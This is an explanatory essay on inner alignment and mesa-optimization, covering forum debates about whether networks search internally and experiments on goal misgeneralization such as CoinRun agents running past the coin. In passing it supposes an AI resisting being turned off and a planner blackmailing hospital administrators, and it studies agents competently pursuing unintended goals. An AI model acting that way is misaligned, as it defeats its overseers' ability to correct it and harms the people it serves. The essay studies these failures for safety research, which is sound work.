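Around 2020, researchers debated on the Alignment Forum whether the term "mesa-optimizer" was too narrow. Barnett argued that humans do not meet the 2019 definition, even though they are supposed to be the standard example of an inner optimizer. Barnett estimated that people usually consider at most three or four alternatives when making a decision, so those alternatives must come mostly from heuristics. Barnett also saw little reason to believe that the brain compares the alternatives against an explicit objective. Humans are nevertheless dangerous, so a system need not be an inner optimizer to be dangerous.

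Wei Dai, another participant, replied that people who carry out elaborate terrorist attacks must have searched through plans. Wei Dai also suggested that the selection stage may train the heuristics, which would make selection the most important part even if heuristics directly produce most behavior. Barnett answered that an objective is explicit only if someone could easily extract it, and predicted that nobody would easily extract a coherent reward function from a human brain.

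Barnett's argument is a stronger objection to the word "explicit" than to the idea of search. People clearly compare plans sometimes, for instance when trying to get out of debt. Barnett also conceded that the argument still lacked detailed examples of AI systems that would fail dangerously without inner optimization.

Vladimir Mikulik, who wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, separated two claims that the paper had combined. The first, which Mikulik was happy to drop, is that agents are well described as optimizers. The second, which Mikulik regarded as the main claim, is that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it, however we describe those goals. The second claim requires only a distinction between a system's goal and the criterion that selected the system, which almost any theory of goals allows.

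Someone who keeps the second claim and drops the first still accepts that trained networks can have unintended goals, but no longer has a reason to say that all such goals come from inner optimizers.

Steven Byrnes thought the debate paid too much attention to whether search explains all of a system's behavior. He imagined three prisoners. Alice is obsessed with escape, and everything she does is meant to help her get out. Carol reads, exercises and makes friends, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends the remaining hour working on his escape, including half an hour of hard thinking.

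Bob resembles Carol psychologically, but for the prison's architect he is much closer to Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, Carol finds all five open with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That calculation doesn't apply to Bob, who will look for a way to make all five fail together. Byrnes concluded that the important question is whether search in pursuit of a misaligned goal explains any non-negligible part of a system's behavior.

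Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who preferred a broader definition, replied that the definition still matters because it affects which solutions people try. If every dangerous system had a clean inner objective, researchers could look for it inside the network and check it, but that might not work on a system like Bob. Byrnes's example supports a concern about inner search and shows why "optimizer or not" is a poor way to sort systems. It doesn't rule out a system that does harm with no search at all.

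### Two approaches to inner alignment

The disagreement about definitions led to two ways of dividing up the alignment problem. In the objective-focused approach, researchers first look for a base objective that rewards the right thing, then try to train a network whose own objective matches it. In the generalization-focused approach, which Shah favors, they first try to get good behavior on the training distribution, then try to ensure that the network doesn't behave catastrophically on any input.

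Hubinger set out the first approach in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), which applies "inner alignment" only to inner optimizers. "Objective robustness" is broader. It requires that an agent's behavioral objective, the goal inferred from what it does, match the base objective closely enough that pursuing it would not be harmful by the base objective's standard. Under these definitions, a network can lack objective robustness, and so have a wrong goal, without being an inner optimizer.

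The scheme runs into the calculator problem when it defines "capability robustness" as continuing to do well on the behavioral objective in new situations. If an observer infers that objective from everything an agent would ever do and treats every action as intended, the agent cannot do badly on it. If the observer allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect odd preferences. If the observer sees only some of the agent's actions, many objectives will fit them. A reviewer of Hubinger's post gave the example of a researcher who builds a dangerous AI without realizing it. The outcome is a disaster, but it is unclear in what sense the researcher lacks capability.

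The generalization-focused approach avoids some of this because it is defined by how a network behaves in new situations. It covers both planners with wrong goals and complicated heuristics that still work competently in new situations, but toward the wrong end. It still needs a rough distinction between a network that becomes inept and one that remains competent in an unwanted direction, which its supporters treat as two ends of a spectrum. The objective-focused approach would be more useful if networks turned out to contain objectives that researchers could find and inspect. Whether they do is an empirical question, and assuming that they do would take the dichotomy for granted.

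### Goals as parts or as patterns

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further and question whether an objective inside a system is the system's goal. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they contrast two views. Goal realism is the view that a goal is an inner part that explains behavior. In the clearest version of this view, a system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that will pursue whatever the slot contains. Goal reductionism is the view that talk of goals is a way to categorize patterns of behavior. On this view, a network learns many rules that different contexts activate, and people may find it useful to describe the result as a goal.

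Their main example is a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate N possible operation plans, has a classifier estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system meets the 2019 definition because it searches among options using an explicit criterion. But its choices also depend on which plans the language model tends to propose, and if N is 1, the classifier has no influence.

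They argue that even a very large N would not produce a cunning plan to avoid lawsuits. The search would instead find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. The classifier learned from past medical plans, so there is no reason to expect it to give its best score to a plan for blackmailing the hospital's administrators.

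This is a good argument against inferring a system's goal directly from its inner objective, but it is weaker as a general argument that inner objectives are irrelevant. The system in the example has a crude classifier with a narrow range of experience. A planner with a better model of the consequences of its actions might pursue its criterion more coherently. Belrose and Pope reply that nobody should assume networks will develop such a criterion, because the classifiers people deliberately train give their extreme scores to strange inputs.

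Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that evolution cannot select frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, since both catch the same flies wherever the dots are usually flies. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope instead conclude that there is no precise inner goal for selection to determine, and that what matters in practice is whether a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

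But the frog's behavior toward a black dot that is not a fly is still a fact, and so is an agent's behavior in a maze with blue doors. A reductionist can reject the precise inner goal and still worry about that behavior. Reductionism also cannot settle the dichotomy by definition, for the same reason that the calculator's objective cannot. If all goals are patterns, some may come from search and others from rules, and we can tell them apart only with evidence about the network.

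### An optimization algorithm without a goal about the world

A network can also run something close to an optimization algorithm without trying to bring about anything in the world. The best-known case involves transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They can do in-context learning, which means using examples in their input to handle a new task while their weights stay fixed. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* using linear regression, where the task is to infer a rule of the form y = Wx from examples and apply it to a new x.

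Suppose the context contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). The squared-error loss is L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)². One step of gradient descent from W = 0, with learning rate η, gives W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

A simplified attention layer can also compute this. Attention compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier ones, weighted by the comparison. Here xᵢ · x is the comparison and yᵢ is the information.

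For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.4, the sum of yᵢxᵢ is 10, so W = 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. If the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the sum is 15, W is 3 and the prediction is 9. The layer has adapted to a new rule without any change to its own weights.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer to see whether it would find this solution. Each task had ten examples with ten input numbers each, and no task appeared twice. The trained layer's loss matched that of one step of gradient descent, and its predictions were almost the same, even on inputs of a different scale than in training. Deeper networks improved on plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the loss. The experiments mostly used a simplified form of attention, and the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

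Later work has extended the theory. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes Ahn and colleagues' finding that a transformer trained to the optimum on this kind of task performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the step by different amounts in different directions. If the transformer has several attention layers, each layer can perform one step. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a related mechanism for classification.

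Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. Critics on the forums objected that the layer contains no general procedure for gradient descent. It computes one formula, which happens to match a gradient step on squared error, and nobody could give it another loss function to minimize, so it does not qualify as an optimizer by Wentworth's standard. A defender asked what would happen if a prompt could switch a network between three loss functions, and conceded that there might be no clear cutoff. The result is similar under Vendrov's standard as under Wentworth's, because a few steps of gradient descent evaluate very few candidates.

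Whether or not the network counts as an optimizer, it has no apparent goal about the world. In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, distinguishes solving optimization problems from pushing the environment in a consistent direction. A program can do the first without the second, and a simple reinforcement learning agent can come to do the second without running an optimization algorithm internally. Skalse compares two computers that solve linear programs, a standard kind of optimization problem. One of them also tries to stop people from turning it off, but it may be the worse solver.

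Hubinger agreed with the distinction but thought the first kind of optimizer could still matter for safety, because every search has an objective that might be the wrong one, and further training could turn a problem solver into a system that searches over its own actions. In the regression transformer, the inner objective is squared error on the examples in the context, and lowering it helps with the task the network was trained for. This algorithm is therefore an example of optimization inside a network without an unintended goal.

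## Why think that competent pursuit of a wrong goal needs inner search?

The regression transformer optimizes without pursuing anything in the world. Step 3 of the argument makes the converse claim, that anything that pursues a goal must be searching for options that score well. Writers on inner optimizers have given three main reasons to believe something like this: search encodes complicated behavior compactly, some tasks seem too hard without it, and it can cope with situations that training never covered. Such reasons might show that search is likely to arise, useful, or necessary. Only showing that it is necessary would support step 3, because a single network that pursued a goal without search would refute the claim, however rare such networks were.

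### Search as a compact policy

The compression argument comes from *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second part of a 2019 work by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. Some tasks require a very complicated policy, and training tends to favor simple learned algorithms. A network could store the right response to every input, or a procedure for working it out. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of possible positions, but one strategy, looking ahead with the help of heuristics, works in all of them and takes far less space than a list of good moves. Looking ahead has no such advantage in tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play.

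A small maze illustrates the saving. Suppose a network has to give the next move from any square toward any target in a maze of 100 squares. There are four directions, so each move takes 2 bits to store. A table with an entry for every position and target has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, or 20,000 bits. The table for a maze of 400 squares needs 320,000 bits, and every new maze needs a new table.

Breadth-first search does the same job with a short program. It marks the squares next to the current position, then the squares next to those, and continues outward until it reaches the target. It then traces the route back to find the first move. If the network receives the maze as part of its input, the program is the same size for all mazes. If the program takes 2,000 bits, it is a tenth the size of the table for one maze and a thousandth the size of the tables for 100 mazes.

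The saving depends on how much the task varies. If the target never moves, the table for one maze shrinks to 100 entries, or 200 bits, which is much shorter than the program. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training on a single maze could still produce a general maze solver, provided the maze is long enough and the pressure toward short programs is strong enough. With the figures above, a list of turns for one fixed route takes 2 bits per move, so the program is shorter only if the route has more than 1,000 moves.

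Wentworth draws a stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, he writes that we can probably rule out a policy made of many computations, each triggered by different situations, because search with a simple objective is so much more compact. But a preference for compact policies makes search likely only where search is the most compact option, and even there it doesn't rule out the alternatives.

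Nor is a compact algorithm always a search. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on a fraction of the possible pairs, such as 30%, and at first it memorized them and did no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. By then, its weights represented each number as a position on a circle, so that it could add numbers by adding angles. Training had replaced something like a table with a compact algorithm, but the algorithm calculates the sum and does not try out plans. (It does give every possible answer a score at the end, as any classifier does.)

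### What search costs

The maze program is short, but it may have to visit 100 squares one after another, whereas the table needs only one lookup. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov objects that the compression argument ignores this difference in running time. The usual measure of a program's complexity is its length, regardless of how long it runs. By that measure, one of the simplest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order. Human programmers favor short programs because their own time is usually worth more than the computer's.

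In gradient descent, by contrast, the architecture fixes the amount of computation and memory in advance, and training looks for the weights that give the best results within that budget. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If visiting a square takes one step, a search that visits 100 squares in turn does not fit. Even a search that fits takes up computation that the network could have used for a better direct policy. Vendrov also doubts that gradient descent favors short programs strongly enough to offset this disadvantage. He thinks training might well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

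*Searching for Search* adds a difficulty specific to transformers, whose layers do not share weights. If a search uses the same evaluation procedure several times in one pass, the network has to learn a separate copy for each use. Suppose the part of the maze program that visits a square takes 500 bits. A hundred copies would take 50,000 bits, more than twice the size of the table, so the search would no longer be the more compact option.

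Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expected that penalizing program length would favor inner optimizers and that penalizing running time would work against them. They also thought inner optimizers would be more likely in networks that can save and reuse intermediate results, since these have more time to compute. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which pressure is stronger in practice.

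Vendrov allows for several exceptions. Training could still favor search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. A network loses little by searching there, so even a weak preference for simplicity might be enough to favor search. Future training methods might also require networks to be encoded in a compressed form, as a brain is encoded in a much smaller genome. And the objection covers only search, so gradient descent might still produce a controller with the wrong target.

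Networks that learned to solve randomized mazes provide a partial test of the maze exception. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so its number of steps is not fixed. It had trained on small mazes without loops, but with 3,000 repetitions it solved all the test mazes of up to 99 by 99 squares. Its method resembled dead-end filling, which closes off every corridor that leads nowhere until only the route remains. The network's output matched that algorithm's on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes, and when a maze had loops, the network left them in its answer, just as the algorithm would. Unlike dead-end filling, however, the network did worse when the starting square could have several open neighbors, with accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes falling from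 100% to 72%.

Dead-end filling finds the route without comparing routes. It would not be very search-like by Vendrov's standard, although Wentworth might count it as a narrow kind of search because it accepts any start and target. So even in the domain where Vendrov most expected search, training may produce another general method.

Another experiment fits the exception better. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a graph, which is a set of points joined by links, in this case one-way, and asked for the next point on a path to a goal. When graphs were generated by a simple random method, the goal was usually only a step or two away, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to look further. A model trained on graphs that made shortcuts useless was nearly perfect. For all points at once, it appeared to store the set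 of points reachable from each. Each layer appeared to merge these sets into larger ones, so the distance the model could search grew exponentially with the number of layers.

This answers part of Vendrov's objection, because a search does not have to proceed square by square. If its reach doubles each round, seven rounds are enough for any route in the 100-square maze, since 2⁷ = 128. But the network would have to keep track of up to 10,000 pairs of squares at once, as many as the table has entries. Saparov and colleagues also found that the models had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and that adding parameters did not solve this.

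### Replies to the cost objection

Wentworth replied to Vendrov that search can take much less computation than trying out whole plans, because there are general ways to produce heuristics. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the solution as a guide to the full one. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, so a search can start with the squares that have the shortest straight-line distance to the target. Wentworth added that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Looking for a free slot first, as in his grocery example, works just as well for planning a workout or a vacation. A network could therefore reuse the same heuristics for many goals.

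He also argues that one general procedure that calls itself to solve subproblems takes less space than many specialized ones. For example, finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a procedure that accepts any start and end can solve both.

Vendrov called the point about heuristics "a strong argument" and said it had made him think algorithms like A* were considerably more likely. He accepted the argument about subproblems only for recurrent networks, which reuse their weights, because a transformer would need another copy of the procedure for each level of subproblems. That restriction matters less for a language model that writes out its reasoning, since the model runs the same weights again for every token.

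Vendrov continued to reject the compression argument itself, and the dispute turned to what "simple" means for a network. Wentworth and another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that simple behaviors occupy more of the space of possible weights. If a behavior depends on fewer of the weights, the others can vary freely, so more settings produce it and training is more likely to find one. This can be put as a description length in bits,

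C = log₂(V / V_b),

where V is the volume of the whole space of weights and V_b is the volume that produces behavior b. A behavior with C = 30 occupies 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much of the space as one with C = 40.

Vendrov objected that, if this were right, a model like GPT-3 should be compressible to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice performance dropped sharply after about a factor of two. He thought gradient descent favors weights with small values, which is not the same as favoring short programs. Lucius Bushnaq replied that freedom in half the directions of weight space would already be a great deal, and that these directions need not line up with individual weights that someone could delete.

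Good evidence supports some preference of this kind. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, drew random weights 100 million times for networks with seven binary inputs, which can compute any of 2¹²⁸ functions. Functions whose 128 outputs formed a simple, compressible pattern came up exponentially more often than complex ones. When the researchers weakened this bias by changing how they drew the initial weights, networks trained on simple functions did worse on new inputs.

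But Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of the outputs, not of the method that produces them. In the 100-square maze, the table and breadth-first search can give exactly the same moves. When they do, they count as the same function, so a preference for simple functions gives no reason to expect one over the other. They differ only on mazes that the table does not cover.

*From SLT to AIT* gives the idea about volume a firmer basis by deriving a bound on the prediction errors of an idealized learner that starts with every setting of the weights equally likely. In this bound, the volume term plays the same role as program length in the classical theory of induction. The post leaves open whether an equal chance for all weights resembles an equal chance for all programs, and describes this as unlikely for some architectures. A similar result in the post for limited time and memory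 applies only to programs that can run within those limits. Vendrov's point about computing requirements therefore still holds, because a search that exceeds the limits gains nothing from being a short program.

Another commenter asked Vendrov why a network had to be either "pure search" or "no search", and expected training to produce many heuristics together with an efficient search that uses them. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum. His example was an algorithm that takes five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters and then acts. He would not call it very search-like, because the result depends almost entirely on whatever sets up the starting point and the error signal. If such mixtures are common, finding that a network does some search will not show that its goal comes from the search.

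### Tasks that seem too hard without search

In the discussion of *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, the commenter dxu argued that a system that can correctly name the best move in a chess position must be doing something like search internally, "since there is no other way to correctly answer this question". Hubinger and colleagues had written more cautiously that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like it.

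One possible answer is that the search can happen outside the network. AlphaZero's hand-coded search runs outside the network that evaluates positions, and a language model can write out its reasoning. dxu replied that AlphaZero's network plays better than 99% of human players even without the search, and took this as a sign of powerful internal planning. dxu also argued that predicting text rewards internal reasoning, because people leave steps out of written proofs and computer code, and the model has to fill these in before it produces the next token.

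The chess example also supports the opposite conclusion. If the network plays that well with the search turned off, perhaps strong play does not require search. Vendrov expected that the same network was not searching, but noted that it had been trained to imitate the results of a search. A commenter replied that it was probably the clearest example of search among current systems. Both sides accept that the network plays well, so its playing strength cannot settle whether it searches.

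Tasks designed to rule out shortcuts are more informative. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses graphs in which several branches of equal length extend from a central point. Given a target at the end of one branch, the model has to name the first point on that branch without writing anything else. Nothing near the center indicates the right branch, and training rewarded only the final answer. A small transformer trained from scratch did better than chance on problems of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt but not fine-tune, reached seven. When the researchers taught a model to write out the steps, it solved twenty-step problems after 20 training updates.

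These results support dxu's view that a network can learn to work through several steps internally when a task requires it, but they are weaker support for the claim that it must search. The small transformer seemed to trace the path backward from the target. Each point on a branch has only one predecessor, so this method never has to choose between alternatives. A task can therefore require several steps of lookahead without requiring the network to compare plans. Networks trained on similar tasks may also use different methods. A transformer described in *Spectral Journey* (2025) learned to find shortest paths using distances between its internal representations, while one trained on trees in earlier work used a step-by-step process spread over its layers.

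The limits that Xu and colleagues found also show that training may not easily find a useful search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 33 steps for eight layers. The paper also shows that gradient descent can find this transformer with suitable examples of written-out reasoning. The small transformer that reached only three steps also had eight layers, though its task was different. One possible reason for such gaps, which Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019, is that gradient descent needs a path of gradual improvements, and half of a search algorithm may bring no improvement.

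If dxu is right about a task, any network that does it well must use search. This would support step 3 for goals that require such tasks, but not for simple ones such as walking to red objects. The claim also assumes limited resources, since a complete table of chess positions would give the best move without search, though nobody could build one.

Even if a task requires search, it doesn't follow that the system doing the search has a wrong goal. A chess program can search for White's best move or Black's, depending on which one someone asks for. The post's author similarly replied to dxu that different characters could share the same machinery for calculation, with each supplying its own goals. dxu answered that such machinery would not have a neat slot for goals and would develop goals of its own, which the training loss does little to determine. This is a separate claim that the difficulty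 of chess does not establish.

### Capabilities that survive new situations

Hubinger's reply to Barnett, about an agent that switches between fixed routines, was that optimization seemed necessary for capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. The reasoning behind this goes back to a simple model in the 2019 work. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, the environment contains N kinds of situation, and each kind needs a completely different policy. Training could spend f(x) bits on building a search that supplies x bits whenever it runs. The total for each situation is then

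(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a search that supplies 10 bits in each situation uses up 500 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each, while one with search gets 500/10 + 10 = 60. With 100 kinds, the network without search gets 10 bits for each and the one with search gets 15. Search gives the network more bits once there are more than 50 kinds of situation, because training has to divide its effort among all of them, while a search can be applied entirely to the one at hand.

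Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important assumption is that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. If a rule such as "keep away from edges" works in most situations, the network does not have to learn it N times, and search loses some of its advantage. Even if this assumption holds, the model shows only that search is useful in varied environments.

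Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, argued for a stronger pressure toward search. Ruthenis's argument was that agents in the real world often face problems for which they cannot have memorized even a roughly correct response, and if failure is fatal, only those that can work out a new solution survive. A commenter on Vendrov's post similarly doubted that a bundle of heuristics could build a steam engine without a long evolutionary process of trial and error. Vendrov thought that humans owe their success more to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge, than to individual skill at search. He also gave AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, as an example of a very capable system that probably does not evaluate many possibilities before it acts.

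Search also may not be the more robust option. Vendrov suspects that, at a given level of capability, search is more brittle than control and more likely to go catastrophically wrong in new conditions. A network can also be robust to one kind of change but not another. The maze network that Knutson and colleagues studied could handle mazes far larger than the ones it was trained on, but it often failed when a maze contained a loop.

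Hubinger does claim that search is necessary, but only for capabilities that remain dangerous in unfamiliar situations, and he was unsure even of that. An agent that walks to red objects in a maze with blue doors needs no new skills, since walking works there just as it did in training. Search is more plausibly required when the agent has to find a way around an obstacle unlike any in its training. The claim would therefore support the dichotomy only for networks that can keep pursuing a wrong goal past such obstacles.

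## Can a collection of rules pursue the wrong goal?

A fixed rule might be enough to make an agent go to red objects. Barnett tried to show that a set of such rules, without any search, could competently steer a more complicated system to the wrong place.

### A lander with three rules

Barnett starts with an agent that works like a switch statement in programming, a list of cases with a response for each. The agent uses its observation to decide which state the world is in, performs the actions stored for that state, and repeats. It never generates alternatives or ranks them.

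The example is a simulated lunar lander. During training, the landing pad is always red, and the agent earns its reward by landing there. What really makes a patch of ground a landing pad is the pair of flags around it, but the agent can succeed without noticing the flags. It might learn these rules instead:

| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
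| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

The uneven thrust moves the craft sideways toward the red ground, and the lower, even thrust lets it sink. In training, this always takes it to the pad. Suppose that after deployment, the pads are blue and a nearby crater is red. The same rules then land the craft in the crater.

Each rule responds only to the present situation, but together they keep the craft on course. Suppose the crater is 40 meters to the left and each pass through the loop moves the craft one meter, so that it will be overhead after 40 passes. If a gust blows it back five meters, the rule for red ground on the left still applies, and the craft gets there after 45 passes. This is control in Demski's sense. But if a ridge stood in the way, the craft might crash into it, because no rule makes it climb. Hubinger thinks search is needed for obstacles of that kind.

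Barnett adds that the agent wouldn't correct itself if it learned more about the world. It was right about where the red ground was. An observer can say that it was mistaken about the landing pad or that it had a different goal, and both descriptions fit its behavior equally well.

Training can produce a policy that consists of rules. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents a method for training decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal in the top right corner of a room containing lava. The goal and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task, and its rules were easy to read. It had learned to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which amounted to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava.

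When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. It had learned the wrong rules, but it did not competently pursue another goal, so it is not a real version of the lander. Neural networks trained on the task failed the same way. After training with random positions, the tree learned to recognize the goal and solved the new rooms too.

### When the rules call a search

Barnett thought that a switch-case agent could become very capable if its responses were complicated subroutines, such as ones that prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that computing a route involves search. The commenter argued that the example works only if the subroutines don't search over actions and the agent doesn't call them in an order that adds up to a search.

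The commenter also sketched a program with one rule for when it is in pain and another for when it sees an attractive mate. Otherwise, it searches for the action that would lead to the most grandchildren. Removing the two rules would make little difference to whether we should call it an optimizer. Barnett replied that the agent was allowed to search, and that the point was only that the search need not be the misaligned part. The commenter then withdrew the objection, calling it a misunderstanding.

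The fault lies in whichever part sets the target, the rule or the search. Suppose the lander has this rule: "If red ground is in view, call the route planner and give it the red ground as the destination." A better planner would only get the craft to the crater sooner. If the rule specified flags instead of red ground, the same planner would take the craft to the pad. The fault is therefore in the rule, even though the system contains a search. In the grandchildren program, the search has its own criterion, so if that criterion is wrong, the fault is in the search.

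Hubinger regarded a switch-case agent with such subroutines as an optimizer whose objective is set by a switch statement. On this view, the lander's rule and planner together have a piecewise objective, which is to reach red ground when it is in view and do something else when it is not. Hubinger thought the agent would still rely on optimization for most of the hard parts of its task.

Barnett answered with the calculator argument that an objective full of special cases explains no more than the rules themselves do. Barnett also expected attempts to extract a single objective to fail on an agent made of nested rules inside a larger loop.

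Hubinger's description is useful for the lander with a planner because it correctly predicts that the craft will take a shortcut if one becomes available. It is much less useful for the lander with three rules, where no part of the program compares outcomes. Hubinger accepted that in simple examples like this one, it can look as if an agent's capabilities carry over to a new situation but its objective does not. The disagreement was about whether this could happen with dangerous capabilities. If flying to the crater counts as pursuing a goal, the three-rule lander refutes step 3 as a claim about all goals.

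### What the CoinRun agent learned

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them.

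In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agent still got through the levels skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, much like the tied rules in the red-door maze.

The agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins placed anywhere in it.

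The agent's score alone can be misleading, because the coin is often on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

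Langosco and colleagues also looked for evidence of what their agent was tracking. They had trained it with an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images of levels with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference.

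They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

This is some evidence against the simplest inner-optimizer explanation. The network contains an explicit estimate of how good a situation is, but the agent does not choose its actions to make that estimate high. The actor could still contain a search that uses some other criterion, and the experiment does not show which computation makes the agent move to the right.

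### Keys, cheese and a yellow gem

Barnett's key-seeking network was a thought experiment. An agent in a maze earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. If chests are plentiful in training, an agent that just heads for keys will come across enough chests on the way.

Langosco and colleagues built a version of this maze. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen.

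We would expect that mistake from a rule like "move toward things that look like keys". But a planner that took the pictures for real keys would make it too, so the mistake isn't proof of such a rule.

In another maze, the agent always found its reward, a piece of cheese, in the upper right corner during training. It kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. A different agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way.

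To say when such behavior counts as pursuing a goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One treats the system as an agent with some reward function R, and the other treats it as a "device" that follows some fixed policy d. The probabilities of the path under the two explanations are

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d),

where η gives the prior probability of each reward function or policy. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average.

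In a small grid-world test, one policy went to the goal's old location from a new starting point. Its path had a −log p of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so it was about e^15.9, or 8 million, times as likely under the agent explanation. A policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere got only about a 7% probability of being an agent.

The test measures only behavior. A table with an arrow for each square, all leading to the old location, would produce the same paths as a planner and so get the same result. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without an inner optimizer and that their experiments do not demonstrate one.

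### What later behavioral experiments add

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives to study when agents learn the wrong goal. The usual objective maximizes average reward. The alternative minimizes the agent's largest regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent gets in a level and the most it could have got there.

Suppose one level in 1,000 has its coin away from the right-hand wall. An agent that ignores the coin there loses only a thousandth of its average reward, but its regret in that level is the whole reward. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training comes close to the best average reward, but not when it comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training but did not always find a policy with the smallest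 worst-case regret.

This result applies equally to rules and planners. Developers can choose training levels that penalize the wrong behavior without knowing how the network produces it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the unintended preferences of such agents are coherent. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then trained most of the agents again, with a new target. Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

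If an agent's preferences are coherent in their sense, it is possible to give each object a score so that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, even though training had never required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects.

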